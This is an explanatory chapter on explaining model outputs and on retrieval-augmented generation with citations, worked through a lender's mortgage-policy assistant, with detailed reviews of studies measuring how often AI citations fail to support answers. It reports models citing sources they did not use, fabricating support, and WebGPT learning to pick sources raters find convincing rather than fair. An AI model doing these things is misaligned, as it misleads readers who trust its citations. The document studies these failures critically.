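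The standard quality metrics did not predict which explanations participants found clear. The all-zeros variant scored best on deletion, a form of the erasure test described earlier, but participants found it the least clear of the eight. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which designers usually assume are easier to read, were associated with lower confidence.

The last row of the table is a concern for lenders, because a lender that compares someone with approved applicants is restricting the background to cases with scores in a chosen range. That comparison suits a refused applicant and fits Regulation B, but participants in this study tended to find it confusing. Telling readers who the comparison group is might help, though the study did not test this. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts and only one dataset concerned fraud, so the results may not carry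 over to trained credit staff.

### Evidence from medicine

Doctors have taken part in many more such studies, with somewhat better results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found 34 studies that measured the effect on clinical decisions. Diagnostic performance improved in 23 of them and did not change significantly in four, including one in which emergency physicians did not alter their diagnoses. In one of the 23, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included SmoothGrad, which highlights the pixels the output is most sensitive to.

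The neurosurgical result is the most encouraging for attributions, but participants saw both predictions and highlighted pixels, and good predictions alone might have produced much of the gain. Separating the two effects requires a control group that sees the prediction without the explanation. Doctors can also check the area SmoothGrad highlights in an image for disease, whereas a reviewer who reads "+10 for missed payments" has only the rest of the file to check.

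Explanations seem to help most when they lead people to trust good systems more and bad ones less. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another 2026 review, reports that explanations often had this effect on clinicians. But explanations occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice, and clinicians often could not tell which individual recommendations were wrong. The lender's reviewer also has to judge whether the recommendation in each file is wrong.

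Studies of SHAP itself in medicine have mostly asked people what they think of it. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report increased their trust in a prediction about heart rhythm. Heart specialists in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP best of three kinds of explanation but wanted all three together, including counterfactuals for difficult cases. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* found that 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their rotas, and that nurses who looked more often were more satisfied. The researchers did not check whether the nurses understood the explanations, and satisfied nurses may have been more willing to read them. In the fraud study, confidence rose without accuracy, so none of these opinions is good evidence of better decisions.

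### Finding faults in the model

Developers use SHAP values to find faults such as a leaked feature, which is a column holding information that won't exist when the model makes its prediction. Suppose the lender's table of past loans includes the number of collection letters sent to each borrower. Staff send those letters only after someone falls behind, so the column predicts default extremely well on old loans but is always zero for a new applicant.

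To find such a column, the developer computes SHAP values for many past loans and averages their sizes for each feature, ignoring the signs. If letters add 27 points for the 10% of borrowers who got them and subtract 3 points for everyone else, the signed values average zero, but their average size is 5.4 points. If the next feature averages 2 points, the developer should ask when staff fill in the letters column. The explanation of a single bad prediction can also help a developer find a spurious feature, as Shanklin and colleagues describe, but they warn that an unfaithful explanation could hide the source of the error and lead the developer to fix the wrong thing.

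SHAP values show that the model relies on the letters, but only someone who knows how the lender works can recognise this as a leak. A leak can also go unnoticed if the same information is spread over 20 collection columns, because each may look unimportant until the developer groups them.

Still, developers are better placed than applicants or reviewers because they can test what the SHAP values suggest. They can delete the column, refit the model and compare the two versions on recent applications, using only the data the lender had when each person applied. If the column was a leak, the original model should lose the advantage it had on old loans. This check is valid even if the SHAP values that prompted it were inaccurate.

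## How a language model answers from retrieved documents and cites them

The lender's policy assistant shows readers the passages its answer is based on so that they can check it. It does this because it writes sentences and has no score to divide among named columns.

Suppose the lender also offers mortgages, and in October 2026 a customer asks the assistant, "Can I pause my mortgage payments if I lose my job?" The lender's document store holds two versions of the policy. The 2024 version allows a pause of three months, and the 2026 version, in force since 1 March, allows six. The right answer is six months, but the assistant could easily retrieve the old policy, answer "three months" and cite that policy accurately.

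### Splitting the documents

Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into short passages, because a whole policy covers too many subjects to compare well with a one-line question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave the method its name, cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. The lender's store might include these three:

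| Passage | Source | Text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 policy | Borrowers who lose their job may pause mortgage payments for up to three months. They must apply before missing a payment, and interest still accrues. |
| B | 2026 policy | Borrowers who lose their job may pause mortgage payments for up to six months. They must apply before missing a payment, and interest still accrues. |
| C | Card terms | Replacing a lost card costs £10. |

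The software can split a document in the wrong place. If passage B ended after its first sentence, the assistant might promise a pause to someone who had already missed a payment. Most passages also lose the policy's date, which is usually on the first page, unless the software copies it into each one.

### Searching by words and by meaning

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It is good at finding exact names and product codes, but it would miss a policy that used "deferral" for the pause and "redundancy" for the job loss.

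Vector search can find such a policy. A model called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software then compares the question's vector q with each passage's vector p, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

To get q · p, it multiplies the vectors' matching numbers and adds up the results. The length |q| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in q. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. If the question's vector is (2, 1, 2), its length is 3, and the passages might compare like this:

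| Passage | Vector | q · p | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2024 policy) | (5, 2, 4) | 20 | 6.71 | 0.994 |
| B (2026 policy) | (5, 3, 4) | 21 | 7.07 | 0.990 |
| C (card terms) | (1, 5, 1) | 9 | 5.20 | 0.577 |

The search puts the card terms far behind, but it ranks the superseded policy first. Passages A and B differ by one word and the question doesn't mention a year, so their order is close to chance. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a policy changes from 30 days to 60 and both versions are almost equally similar to the question.

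Which kind of search works better depends on the task. When Lewis and colleagues tested their system on questions people had typed into Google, it answered 44.0% correctly with vector search and 31.8% with keyword search. Keyword search did slightly better at checking factual claims, perhaps because those claims mostly concern named people and things. The lender therefore runs both searches and merges the results.

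### Choosing the current version

The search returns perhaps 50 candidate passages, which a slower program then reranks. The reranker is often a model that processes the question and a passage together, so it can detect that a passage about pausing card payments doesn't answer a question about mortgages. But passages A and B answer the question equally well, so the reranker also needs their dates.

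Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, add the dates with this formula:

score = (1 − α) × S + α × T, where T = e^(−γz)

S is the similarity from the search, T measures how well the passage's dates fit the question, and α is the weight on dates. The number z runs from 0 for the candidate whose dates fit best to 1 for the one whose dates fit worst, and γ sets the size of the penalty. If A and B are the only candidates, z is 1 for A and 0 for B. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the scores are

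A: 0.5 × 0.994 + 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.681

B: 0.5 × 0.990 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.995.

The current policy ranks well ahead. Nam and colleagues report improvements of up to 28.6% on a standard measure of ranking quality. But a language model generated the policies and questions in their test, so a real manual may be harder. They also point out that a reranker can't recover a passage the search missed.

Sometimes an older version is the right one. Nam and colleagues' test includes old rules that still apply to people who joined earlier, such as the graduation requirements for students who enrolled before 2021. If the 2026 policy covered only new mortgages, a customer with an older one would still get three months. The assistant would then have to ask when the customer took out the mortgage, or give both answers.

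Some systems explicitly record versions. In an example from *VersionRAG* (2025), an ordinary search for a question about version 15.14.0 of the programming tool Node.js also returned passages about versions 14.21.3 and 16.20.2. The paper's method stores the versions and the changes between them in a graph. According to *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings*, this method raised accuracy on a set of questions about versioned documents from 58% to 90%.

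The lender could more simply mark the 2024 policy as withdrawn and exclude it from searches, if no customer is still on the old terms. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) examines whether a record can still determine what an AI agent does after the store has marked it invalid. It proposes checking that a record is current when the software reads it.

### Building the prompt and writing the answer

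The software now assembles the prompt, which starts with an instruction to answer only from the passages and cite them. The passages follow, with their numbers, titles and dates, and then the question. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) used much the same layout, with two sample answers to show the model the format.

If the prompt includes too few passages, it may leave out the one that matters. On one of Gao and colleagues' sets of questions, the top five passages contained only 56.8% of the answers. Including 20 passages instead of five raised GPT-4's score for correct answers from 41.3% to 44.4%. Extra passages didn't help the weaker ChatGPT model of the time, and irrelevant ones could distract both models. Current models accept much longer prompts, so the lender could often include the whole policy.

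Both versions may still end up in the prompt. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) describes a building project whose required grade of concrete changed across documents from 2020, 2022 and 2024. A search returns all three, and the paper claims this practically guarantees a wrong or conflicting answer. That seems too strong if every passage includes its date, since the model can then compare the dates. It is much more plausible if the dates were lost when the software split the documents.

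The model then writes the answer one token at a time. A good answer would be that the customer can pause payments for up to six months, must apply before missing one, and will still owe interest for the period. Even with passage B in the prompt, the model might leave out the condition, blend the two versions into "three to six months", or answer from what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Answering from training is useful for general knowledge but risky here, because the model may reproduce another bank's rules.

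Lewis and colleagues also measured the effect of an out-of-date store. They built one store from the Wikipedia of December 2016 and another from that of December 2018, and asked who held 82 political offices that had changed hands in between:

| Store | Correct about 2016 | Correct about 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia in 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| Wikipedia in 2018 | 12% | 68% |

Replacing the store updated most of the answers without retraining, which is a major advantage of the method. But the assistant will probably keep answering "three months" if nobody adds the 2026 policy to the store.

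### Ways to attach citations

The simplest way to get citations is to have the model write a passage's number after each statement. The model predicts that number the same way it predicts any other token, so it can write the wrong number or one that matches no passage.

Alternatively, software can find a passage to match each statement in a finished answer. Older methods count shared words, which works badly. Suppose the lender has deleted the 2024 policy, but the model still reproduces it, writing, "Borrowers who lose their job may pause mortgage payments for up to three months." That sentence shares 13 of its 14 words with the first sentence of passage B, which contradicts it. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) makes the same criticism of word matching and proposes training a language model to correct the citations without changing the answer's text.

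A passage supports a statement if someone who read the passage would conclude that the statement is true. Software can also test this by meaning, with an entailment model that judges whether one text implies another.

Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer from memory and then matched passages to its statements by vector search. The passages fully supported 26.7% of the statements, compared with 73.6% when the model had passages in its prompt and cited them as it wrote. Much of that gap probably comes from giving the model the passages before it answered, rather than from the timing of the citations.

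Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, more directly compared citing during writing with adding citations afterwards, and they recommend adding them afterwards for most high-stakes uses. On Gao and colleagues' benchmark, the most advanced method that added citations afterwards covered 75% of the sources it should have cited, compared with 37% for the most advanced method that cited during writing. On a fact-checking dataset, citing during writing scored higher for correctness (94% against 75%) but covered far fewer of the sources (27% against 74%).

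Those last figures are puzzling. The paper calculates correctness from precision (the share of the citations given that are right) and recall (the share of the right citations that are given), and it defines coverage in almost the same words as recall. A recall of 27% would limit correctness to 43%. The two approaches also used different software, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of timing alone.

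### Exact quotations

The lender could instead use a service that returns exact quotations, such as the one described in Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a feature of its Claude models. The developer sends documents with the question, and the service splits the documents into sentences. The answer comes back in blocks of text, and a block that makes a claim can have a list of citations. Each citation contains the exact words from the document and their position, as a range of characters or pages. The model writes only a short reference, which software turns into the quotation, so the model can't misquote.

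Anthropic guarantees that the citations point to real places in the supplied documents, but not that every claim has one. It advises developers who extract data this way to check that each value has a citation. The developer can also attach background information that the model reads but can't cite. If the lender put "in force from 1 March 2026" only there, the assistant could use the date but couldn't cite it to the customer, so the lender should put the date in the policy text itself.

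The programmer Simon Willison notes that developers who use the feature still have to build most of the retrieval. If that retrieval supplies only the 2024 policy, the customer will get an exact quotation of the wrong rule.

### Checking statements before release

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, add checks before the final answer. Their system has three stages:

1. The language model drafts an answer with citations from all the passages, and an entailment model discards any statement that its cited passages don't support.
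2. The language model considers each passage separately, decides whether it is useful, and if so answers from that passage alone. The entailment model checks these statements too.
3. The language model merges the surviving statements into one answer and keeps their citations.

With five passages, this can take 12 calls to the language model: one for the draft, five to judge usefulness, five to answer from one passage each and one to merge. In a test with a small Llama 3 model, removing the entailment checks reduced a combined score for citation quality from 77.7 to 68.9 but left the score for correct answers at 41.6.

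The gain in citation quality may be smaller than it looks, because VeriCite filters statements with the same entailment model that Gao and colleagues' benchmark uses to score citations. VeriCite also doesn't repeat the check after the final merge, although the language model could alter a statement during that step. For the mortgage question, the larger problem is that an answer of "three months" citing passage A would pass every check, because passage A does support it.

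### How much text to cite

The assistant could cite the whole 2026 policy, one sentence of it, or only a few words. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers and found that 43% covered citations to whole documents and 40% covered citations to paragraphs. Only 12% covered citations to sentences and 2% to individual tokens, though these finer citations were becoming more common.

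A link to a 40-page policy is of little use to the customer, but a single cited sentence can include irrelevant text and still lack context the customer needs. Suppose the assistant tells the customer to apply before missing a payment and cites the second sentence of passage B. Half of that sentence is about interest, which is irrelevant to the claim, and it starts with "They", so the customer can't tell who has to apply.

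Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose citing only the relevant parts of sentences and adding the nearest earlier clause that names the subject. For this claim, the citation would be "Borrowers who lose their job" together with "must apply before missing a payment". They labelled 800 examples by hand, and half needed two or more separate pieces of text. They chose the examples to cover such cases, so the proportion doesn't show how common these cases are.

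When citing a lender's policies, quoting too little is more dangerous than quoting too much, because a short quote may cut off an exception. The assistant could show the full paragraph with the exact words highlighted, so the customer can find the rule quickly and still see the conditions around it.

### How models learned to cite

Lewis and colleagues' system of 2020 retrieved passages but didn't cite them. It considered each passage separately and combined the results:

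P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the retrieved passages. Suppose the search gives a probability of 0.52 to passage A, the old policy, which says "three months", and 0.48 to passage B, which says "six months". Given either passage, the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to that passage's answer and 0.05 to the other. Then "three months" gets 0.52 × 0.90 + 0.48 × 0.05 = 0.492 and "six months" gets 0.458, so the old policy's answer is slightly more probable. With this design, developers could calculate how much each passage contributed to an answer. Most systems now put all the passages into one prompt, which gives no such breakdown.

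OpenAI then trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and collect its own evidence. The model could send a search, open a link, scroll, or save a quotation, and then wrote its answer from the saved quotations (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021, *WebGPT*). It learned from about 6,000 demonstrations by people and 21,500 comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers.

The quotations let raters judge accuracy without doing their own research, but Nakano and colleagues warn that the training also rewards a model for picking sources that raters find convincing, even if those sources don't represent the evidence fairly. The model also sometimes quoted unreliable sources. In one test, it answered that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

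In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's GopherCite to give a word-for-word quotation with each answer. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation was enough to show it was true. After an initial round of training, the largest model copied its quotations perfectly about 75% of the time. To prevent the remaining mistakes, the researchers restricted the model to text from the source while it was quoting.

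Gao and colleagues showed that by 2023 general-purpose models could cite sources when prompted to. Schreieder and colleagues counted 28 papers on the subject that year and 96 the next. Researchers still train models specifically to cite. *C²-Cite* (2026), for example, is designed to connect citation markers more closely with the content they refer to. Qian and colleagues note that such training needs a lot of labelled data and computing power, so a lender would normally leave it to the company that supplies the model.

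### Agents that search repeatedly

Current research agents, such as the "deep research" tools from OpenAI and Google, work similarly to WebGPT. A manager at the lender might ask one for a report comparing the lender's job-loss policy with those of its competitors. The agent would divide the task into smaller questions, search, read the results, search again for whatever is missing, and write several pages with citations.

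When Gao and colleagues let ChatGPT search repeatedly while it wrote, the share of fully supported statements fell from 73.6% to 58.3%. The 2023 model had not been trained for the task, so the result is poor evidence about current agents.

A longer report has more chances for error. If an agent looks up 20 policies and has an independent 5% chance of using a superseded version each time, the chance that the report includes at least one outdated policy is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. One mistake can also lead to others if the agent bases later searches on it. But an agent that finds conflicting figures, such as "three months" and "six months", can search for their dates, while a system that searches only once has to answer from the documents it already retrieved.

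### What a citation explains

A citation lets the customer check the answer but doesn't show how the model reached it. Menick and colleagues say they did not try to guarantee that a quotation reflects the reason the model made its claim. GopherCite writes the claim first and then chooses a quotation to fit it. If software attaches passages to an answer that a model wrote from memory, those passages can't have influenced the answer.

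The lender can explain the retrieval much more fully than the model's answer, because searching and reranking are calculations that it can record and repeat. If a customer complains about being told "three months", the lender can check the records to see whether passage B was missing from the store, ranked too low or left out of the prompt. If passage B was in the prompt and the model still answered "three months", the lender can't tell why from the records.

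The customer is less able to catch this mistake, because opening the citation would show the 2024 policy and appear to confirm the answer. They would have to notice the policy's date and suspect that a newer version existed. Nakano and colleagues warn that citations make answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely on them too much.

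## How often cited sources support the answer

The lender would have to check a large sample of its assistant's citations to find out how often the cited passage doesn't support the answer. Researchers who have done this for AI search tools usually find that a large minority of citations fail, though the exact figure depends heavily on what they count and who judges.

### Citation recall and citation precision

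Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their cited passages fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement. Suppose the customer who asked about losing their job gets the four-sentence answer below. Passage A is the withdrawn 2024 policy, B is the current one and C is the card terms.

| Sentence | Cited passages | Fully supported? | Citations that support it |
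|---|---|---|---|
| You can pause mortgage payments for up to six months if you lose your job. | B | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| You must apply before you miss a payment. | B, C | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Interest still accrues during the pause. | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The pause will not affect your credit record. | B | No | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 3/4, or 75%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. If the assistant dropped the citation to the card terms and the one after the last sentence, precision would rise to 100%. Recall would stay at 75%, because nothing supports the claim about credit records. A lender that tracked only precision could miss unsupported statements that have no citation.

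Neither measure shows whether the answer is true or the source is good. The sentence about interest counts as a success although it cites a withdrawn policy. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *CiteEval* that a supporting citation gets full marks even when the search also returned a more reliable source, and that a partly supporting citation can get none even when the search found nothing better.

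Researchers also use many other measures. Schreieder and colleagues surveyed 300 metrics, so two papers that report "citation quality" may have measured different things.

### How people and software judge support

Xu and colleagues had annotators assess 1,200 answers by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3 models, each based on ten retrieved passages. Three annotators first decided independently where each sentence came from. They traced 87.0% of sentences to the passages. The rest repeated the question, followed from earlier sentences or came from the model's own knowledge.

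Xu and colleagues argue that those other sentences need no citation, though they can count as failures under ordinary recall. Their argument is reasonable for a sentence like "So if you pause in November, you start paying again in May", which follows from the six-month limit. The argument is weaker for the 3.1% of sentences that came from the model's own knowledge, because a lender wants to catch claims that its policies don't contain.

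The annotators then corrected the citations and rated them from 1 to 5. They left 67.8% of citations unchanged. Additions made up 19.4% of their decisions and deletions 12.7%, so missing citations were more common than bad ones. They agreed well on the ratings, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.774, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Checking by hand is slow, so most researchers use software. One option is an entailment model, as in VeriCite. Another is to give a language model the statement and the source and ask for a verdict. Xu and colleagues compared several such judges with their annotators:

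| Judge | Correlation with people, single statements | Correlation with people, whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model (recall) | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o (recall) | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Xu and colleagues' own method, using GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The comparison favours their own method, which they designed around the same principles as the annotators' instructions. The low correlations show that a good score from an entailment model is weak evidence that people would be happy with the citations. They don't prove that entailment models often misjudge support, because the annotators also marked down citations that were redundant or less credible, which these models aren't designed to detect.

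### Different ways for a citation to fail

A citation may name a source that doesn't exist, such as a "2025 hardship policy" that the lender never wrote. Software can easily prevent this in a closed document store by rejecting any citation that doesn't match a retrieved passage.

A citation may also point to a real source that doesn't support the claim, like the citation of passage B for the statement about credit records. Hallucinated sources and inaccurate attribution are separate entries in a toolkit from the BBC/EBU team that studied AI answers about news. A reader can detect an invented source by searching for it, but has to read a real one to find out that it was misused.

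Finally, an answer may accurately reflect a poor or outdated source. An answer based only on the 2024 policy could score 100% on both recall and precision and still give the customer the wrong rule.

### CiteTrace

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built the CiteTrace dataset to measure both misused sources and unsuitable ones. They took 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they put every question to ten models with web search. They downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o mini judge 761,495 citations.

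To measure fidelity, the judge compared the text that carried each citation with the cited page and chose one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The page contains the claim | 61.2% |
| Amplified | The page makes a weaker or narrower claim | 7.1% |
| Contradicted | The page argues the opposite | 1.1% |
| Misattributed | The page has only loosely related material | 6.1% |
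| Fabricated | The claim is not on the page | 24.5% |

Seo and colleagues report that 30.6% of citations are unfaithful to their source, the sum of the last two rows. That figure leaves out citations to pages that argue the opposite, which is odd because those citations mislead readers badly. If only full support counts, as in the definition of precision above, 38.8% of citations fail.

A claim labelled "fabricated" can still be true. In one of the paper's examples, a Grok model correctly described the design of an image-recognition system but cited a tutorial that lacked those details. The label is more doubtful in another example, where GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge called this fabricated, and a keyword search of the page for "99.4%" found nothing. But the page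 estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, a death rate of 0.63%, which supports GPT-5's figure. Some of the other "fabricated" claims may also be correct inferences from the cited pages.

Seo and colleagues scored each type of publisher from 1 to 5 for its suitability to each subject. A blog scores 1 for medicine but 4 for everyday topics, and a forum scores 1 for law but 5 for programming. Of all citations, 27.1% came from unsuitable types of source, meaning those that scored 2 or less. The figure was 38.3% for medicine, law and finance, and 21.1% for all other subjects.

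A hundred specialists, ten for each subject, rated the combinations independently and broadly agreed with the scores. But the scores depend on the type of publisher of a page, not on its quality or date, so a careful doctor's blog fails and an official page with outdated advice gets the top score. The lender's 2024 and 2026 policies would score the same.

### Faithful models with poor sources

Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. The last column below shows the share of answers with at least one failing citation. That share includes a third, rarer kind of failure, in which the page's purpose doesn't suit the question, as when an answer to a factual question cites an advertisement.

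| Model | Unfaithful citations | Unsuitable sources | Answers with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 89.5% |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 94.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% | 95.0% |
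| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.8% | 14.2% | 89.7% |

GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official sources and 5.3% from blogs and social media. The Claude models took about 12% from official sources and about a third from blogs. On a question about exercising after giving blood, Claude Haiku 4.5 accurately reported what a fitness app's blog said, but the blog is a poor source for medical advice.

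The paper's abstract says that up to 96% of users encounter at least one misleading citation, while its introduction says up to 90%. The table supports the higher figure, since four models exceed 90% and the highest is 96.1%. But these are percentages of answers, and the study didn't observe any users.

The share of answers with a failure also depends heavily on how many citations each answer has. If every citation has an independent 10% chance of failing, 41% of answers with five citations will contain at least one failure, as will 72% of those with 12. The two Claude models had similar failure rates per citation, but Sonnet averaged 12.7 citations per answer and Haiku 5.3. A model could do better in the last column by giving fewer citations, but this would not help readers check its answers.

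### How far to trust the CiteTrace figures

GPT-4o mini made every judgement. Its fidelity labels matched the majority label of three people in 90.5% of 200 test cases. That is good agreement, but small error rates can shift the totals. If the model mislabelled 8% of good citations and 8% of bad ones, a true failure rate of 27% would be measured as 31%.

Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the cited pages. Downloads failed for 67.9% of forum pages and 55.0% of blogs and social media pages, so they call their failure rates lower bounds. That claim is too strong for the suitability failure rate, because another quarter of the missing pages were PDFs and office documents. They report that the missing PDFs were concentrated among research and official sources, whose absence makes the measured rate look worse.

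Another problem is that the researchers' method of extracting the text to check varied by company. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the last two sentences before each citation marker, so a citation meant for only one of those sentences could fail the check because of the other. For Claude, the paper lists a field called "cited_text", which Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation defines as up to 150 characters of the cited content. If the researchers used that field as described, the judge compared the source's words with the source itself. Claude's low rate of unfaithful citations would then be weak evidence that the sources support the sentences Claude wrote. The conflict between fidelity and suitability would still appear among the other eight models.

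Seo and colleagues calculate that the choice of company accounts for 88% of the variation between models in fidelity and 96% in suitability. They suspect the companies' search systems are the main cause. This is plausible for suitability, because a model can cite only what its search returns. For fidelity, the different ways of extracting the text could explain part of the gap. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the search from that of the model, and that the rankings could reverse within a few months.

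The share of citations that led to pages that wouldn't open ranged from 2.1% to 15.5% across models, and was above 14% for both Gemini models. A broken link may still refer to a real source. For example, GPT-5 cited a real US climate assessment on a government website that had closed in June 2025.

### Search engines, law, medicine and news

A 2023 audit by Nelson Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences that AI search engines generated. The engines have changed so much since then that this figure is now mainly of historical interest.

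In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on about 200 questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support its claim. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. They search curated legal databases, so a trustworthy collection of documents was not enough to prevent errors. This is relevant to the lender, whose assistant also searches a closed collection.

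In 2025, Wu and colleagues published SourceCheckup, an automatic checker for sources cited in medical answers. Seo and colleagues cite the study's finding that up to 90% of answers lacked full support from their sources. That figure counts any answer with even one unsupported statement, so it isn't comparable with CiteTrace's 30.6%, which is a share of citations. About 30% of statements from the best system tested, GPT-4o with web search, were still unsupported. The models in the study are now old.

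The largest study of AI answers about news is the European Broadcasting Union (EBU)'s *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which involved 22 public service media organisations, including the BBC, in 18 countries and 14 languages. Professional journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers from the 2025 versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*. They found significant problems in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems affected 31% and accuracy problems 20%, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

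Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, mostly because of poor sourcing, according to a press release from the EBU (2025). If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%, so the overall figure overstates their rate. The press release also reports some improvement since an earlier BBC study.

The journalists' ratings have an advantage over CiteTrace because they don't depend on an automatic judge. But the 31% doesn't measure citation precision, because sourcing problems include missing or misleading attributions as well as citations that fail to support their claims. The EBU was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Advanced Television was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026.

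### Whether people open citations

These failures would matter less if people checked the sources. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Even if those users opened every link, three quarters of bad citations would go unchecked.

A lower figure comes from the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, 4% of respondents in 27 countries and territories always or often click from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The 4% is a share of all respondents, but only about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week. If everyone who always or often clicks were in that group, the rate among weekly users would be around 40%. Both surveys also rely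 on self-reports, and people may overstate how carefully they check.

Citations can raise trust even when nobody opens them. In an experiment that Ding and colleagues reported in 2025, people trusted answers more with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. That may be because they saw that the random citations were poor, or because people who already had doubts were more likely to check. Seo and colleagues also cite evidence that more citations make an answer seem more credible, whether or not the sources support it.

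The lender hosts its own policies, so it can count how often customers open them instead of relying on surveys. It can also show the policy's date next to the answer, so customers can check it without opening the policy.

### What reduces failures

Giving the model the passages before it writes has produced the biggest measured improvement, nearly tripling the share of fully supported statements in Gao and colleagues' 2023 test. Checking draft statements also improved VeriCite's citation score.

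Reasoning before answering may help too, but the evidence is mixed. In CiteTrace, 18.0% of citations from Perplexity's reasoning model were unfaithful, compared with 34.1% from its ordinary model. The reasoning model also gave far fewer citations per answer, so it may have been more selective. xAI's reasoning model was slightly worse than its ordinary one. Reasoning barely changed the share of unsuitable sources at either company, presumably because the search had already determined which pages the model could cite.

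Larger models didn't reliably do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly worse than the smaller Haiku on both measures, while GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini by 2.6 percentage points on fidelity and 6.3 on suitability. A lender that upgrades its model but leaves its search unchanged is therefore unlikely to see much improvement in the sources.

Seo and colleagues suggest filtering out unsuitable sources for medical, legal and financial questions, but they did not test this. The lender could likewise exclude withdrawn policies from the search, though the model could still cite the current policy for a claim the policy doesn't support.

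The lender can test whether a change has worked by having staff check a random sample of citations before and after it. With 400 citations and a failure rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, or somewhat more if many citations come from the same answers. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 30% to 18%, but not one from 30% to 28%. Staff should also check sentences without citations, and record separately whether each cited policy was in force, since precision and recall don't measure whether the assistant used an old policy.

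## Whether the cited source produced the answer

A passage can support an answer that the model would have given without it. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that interest still accrues during a payment pause, and cites the 2026 policy. The policy contains that rule, so the citation is correct. But many lenders have the same rule, and the model may have learned it in training, written it from memory, and then cited a passage that agreed. The citation would then be unfaithful, because a citation is faithful only if the model used the cited passage to produce the answer.

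In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set three conditions for a faithful citation. The document must have been retrieved, it must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that fits. In their example, a model that already knows the capital of Germany might cite a document that names Berlin as the capital, or one that only praises Berlin's nightlife. A reader who opens the documents can see that the second doesn't support the answer, but can't tell whether the model used the first to produce it.

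### Phrases planted in the wrong documents

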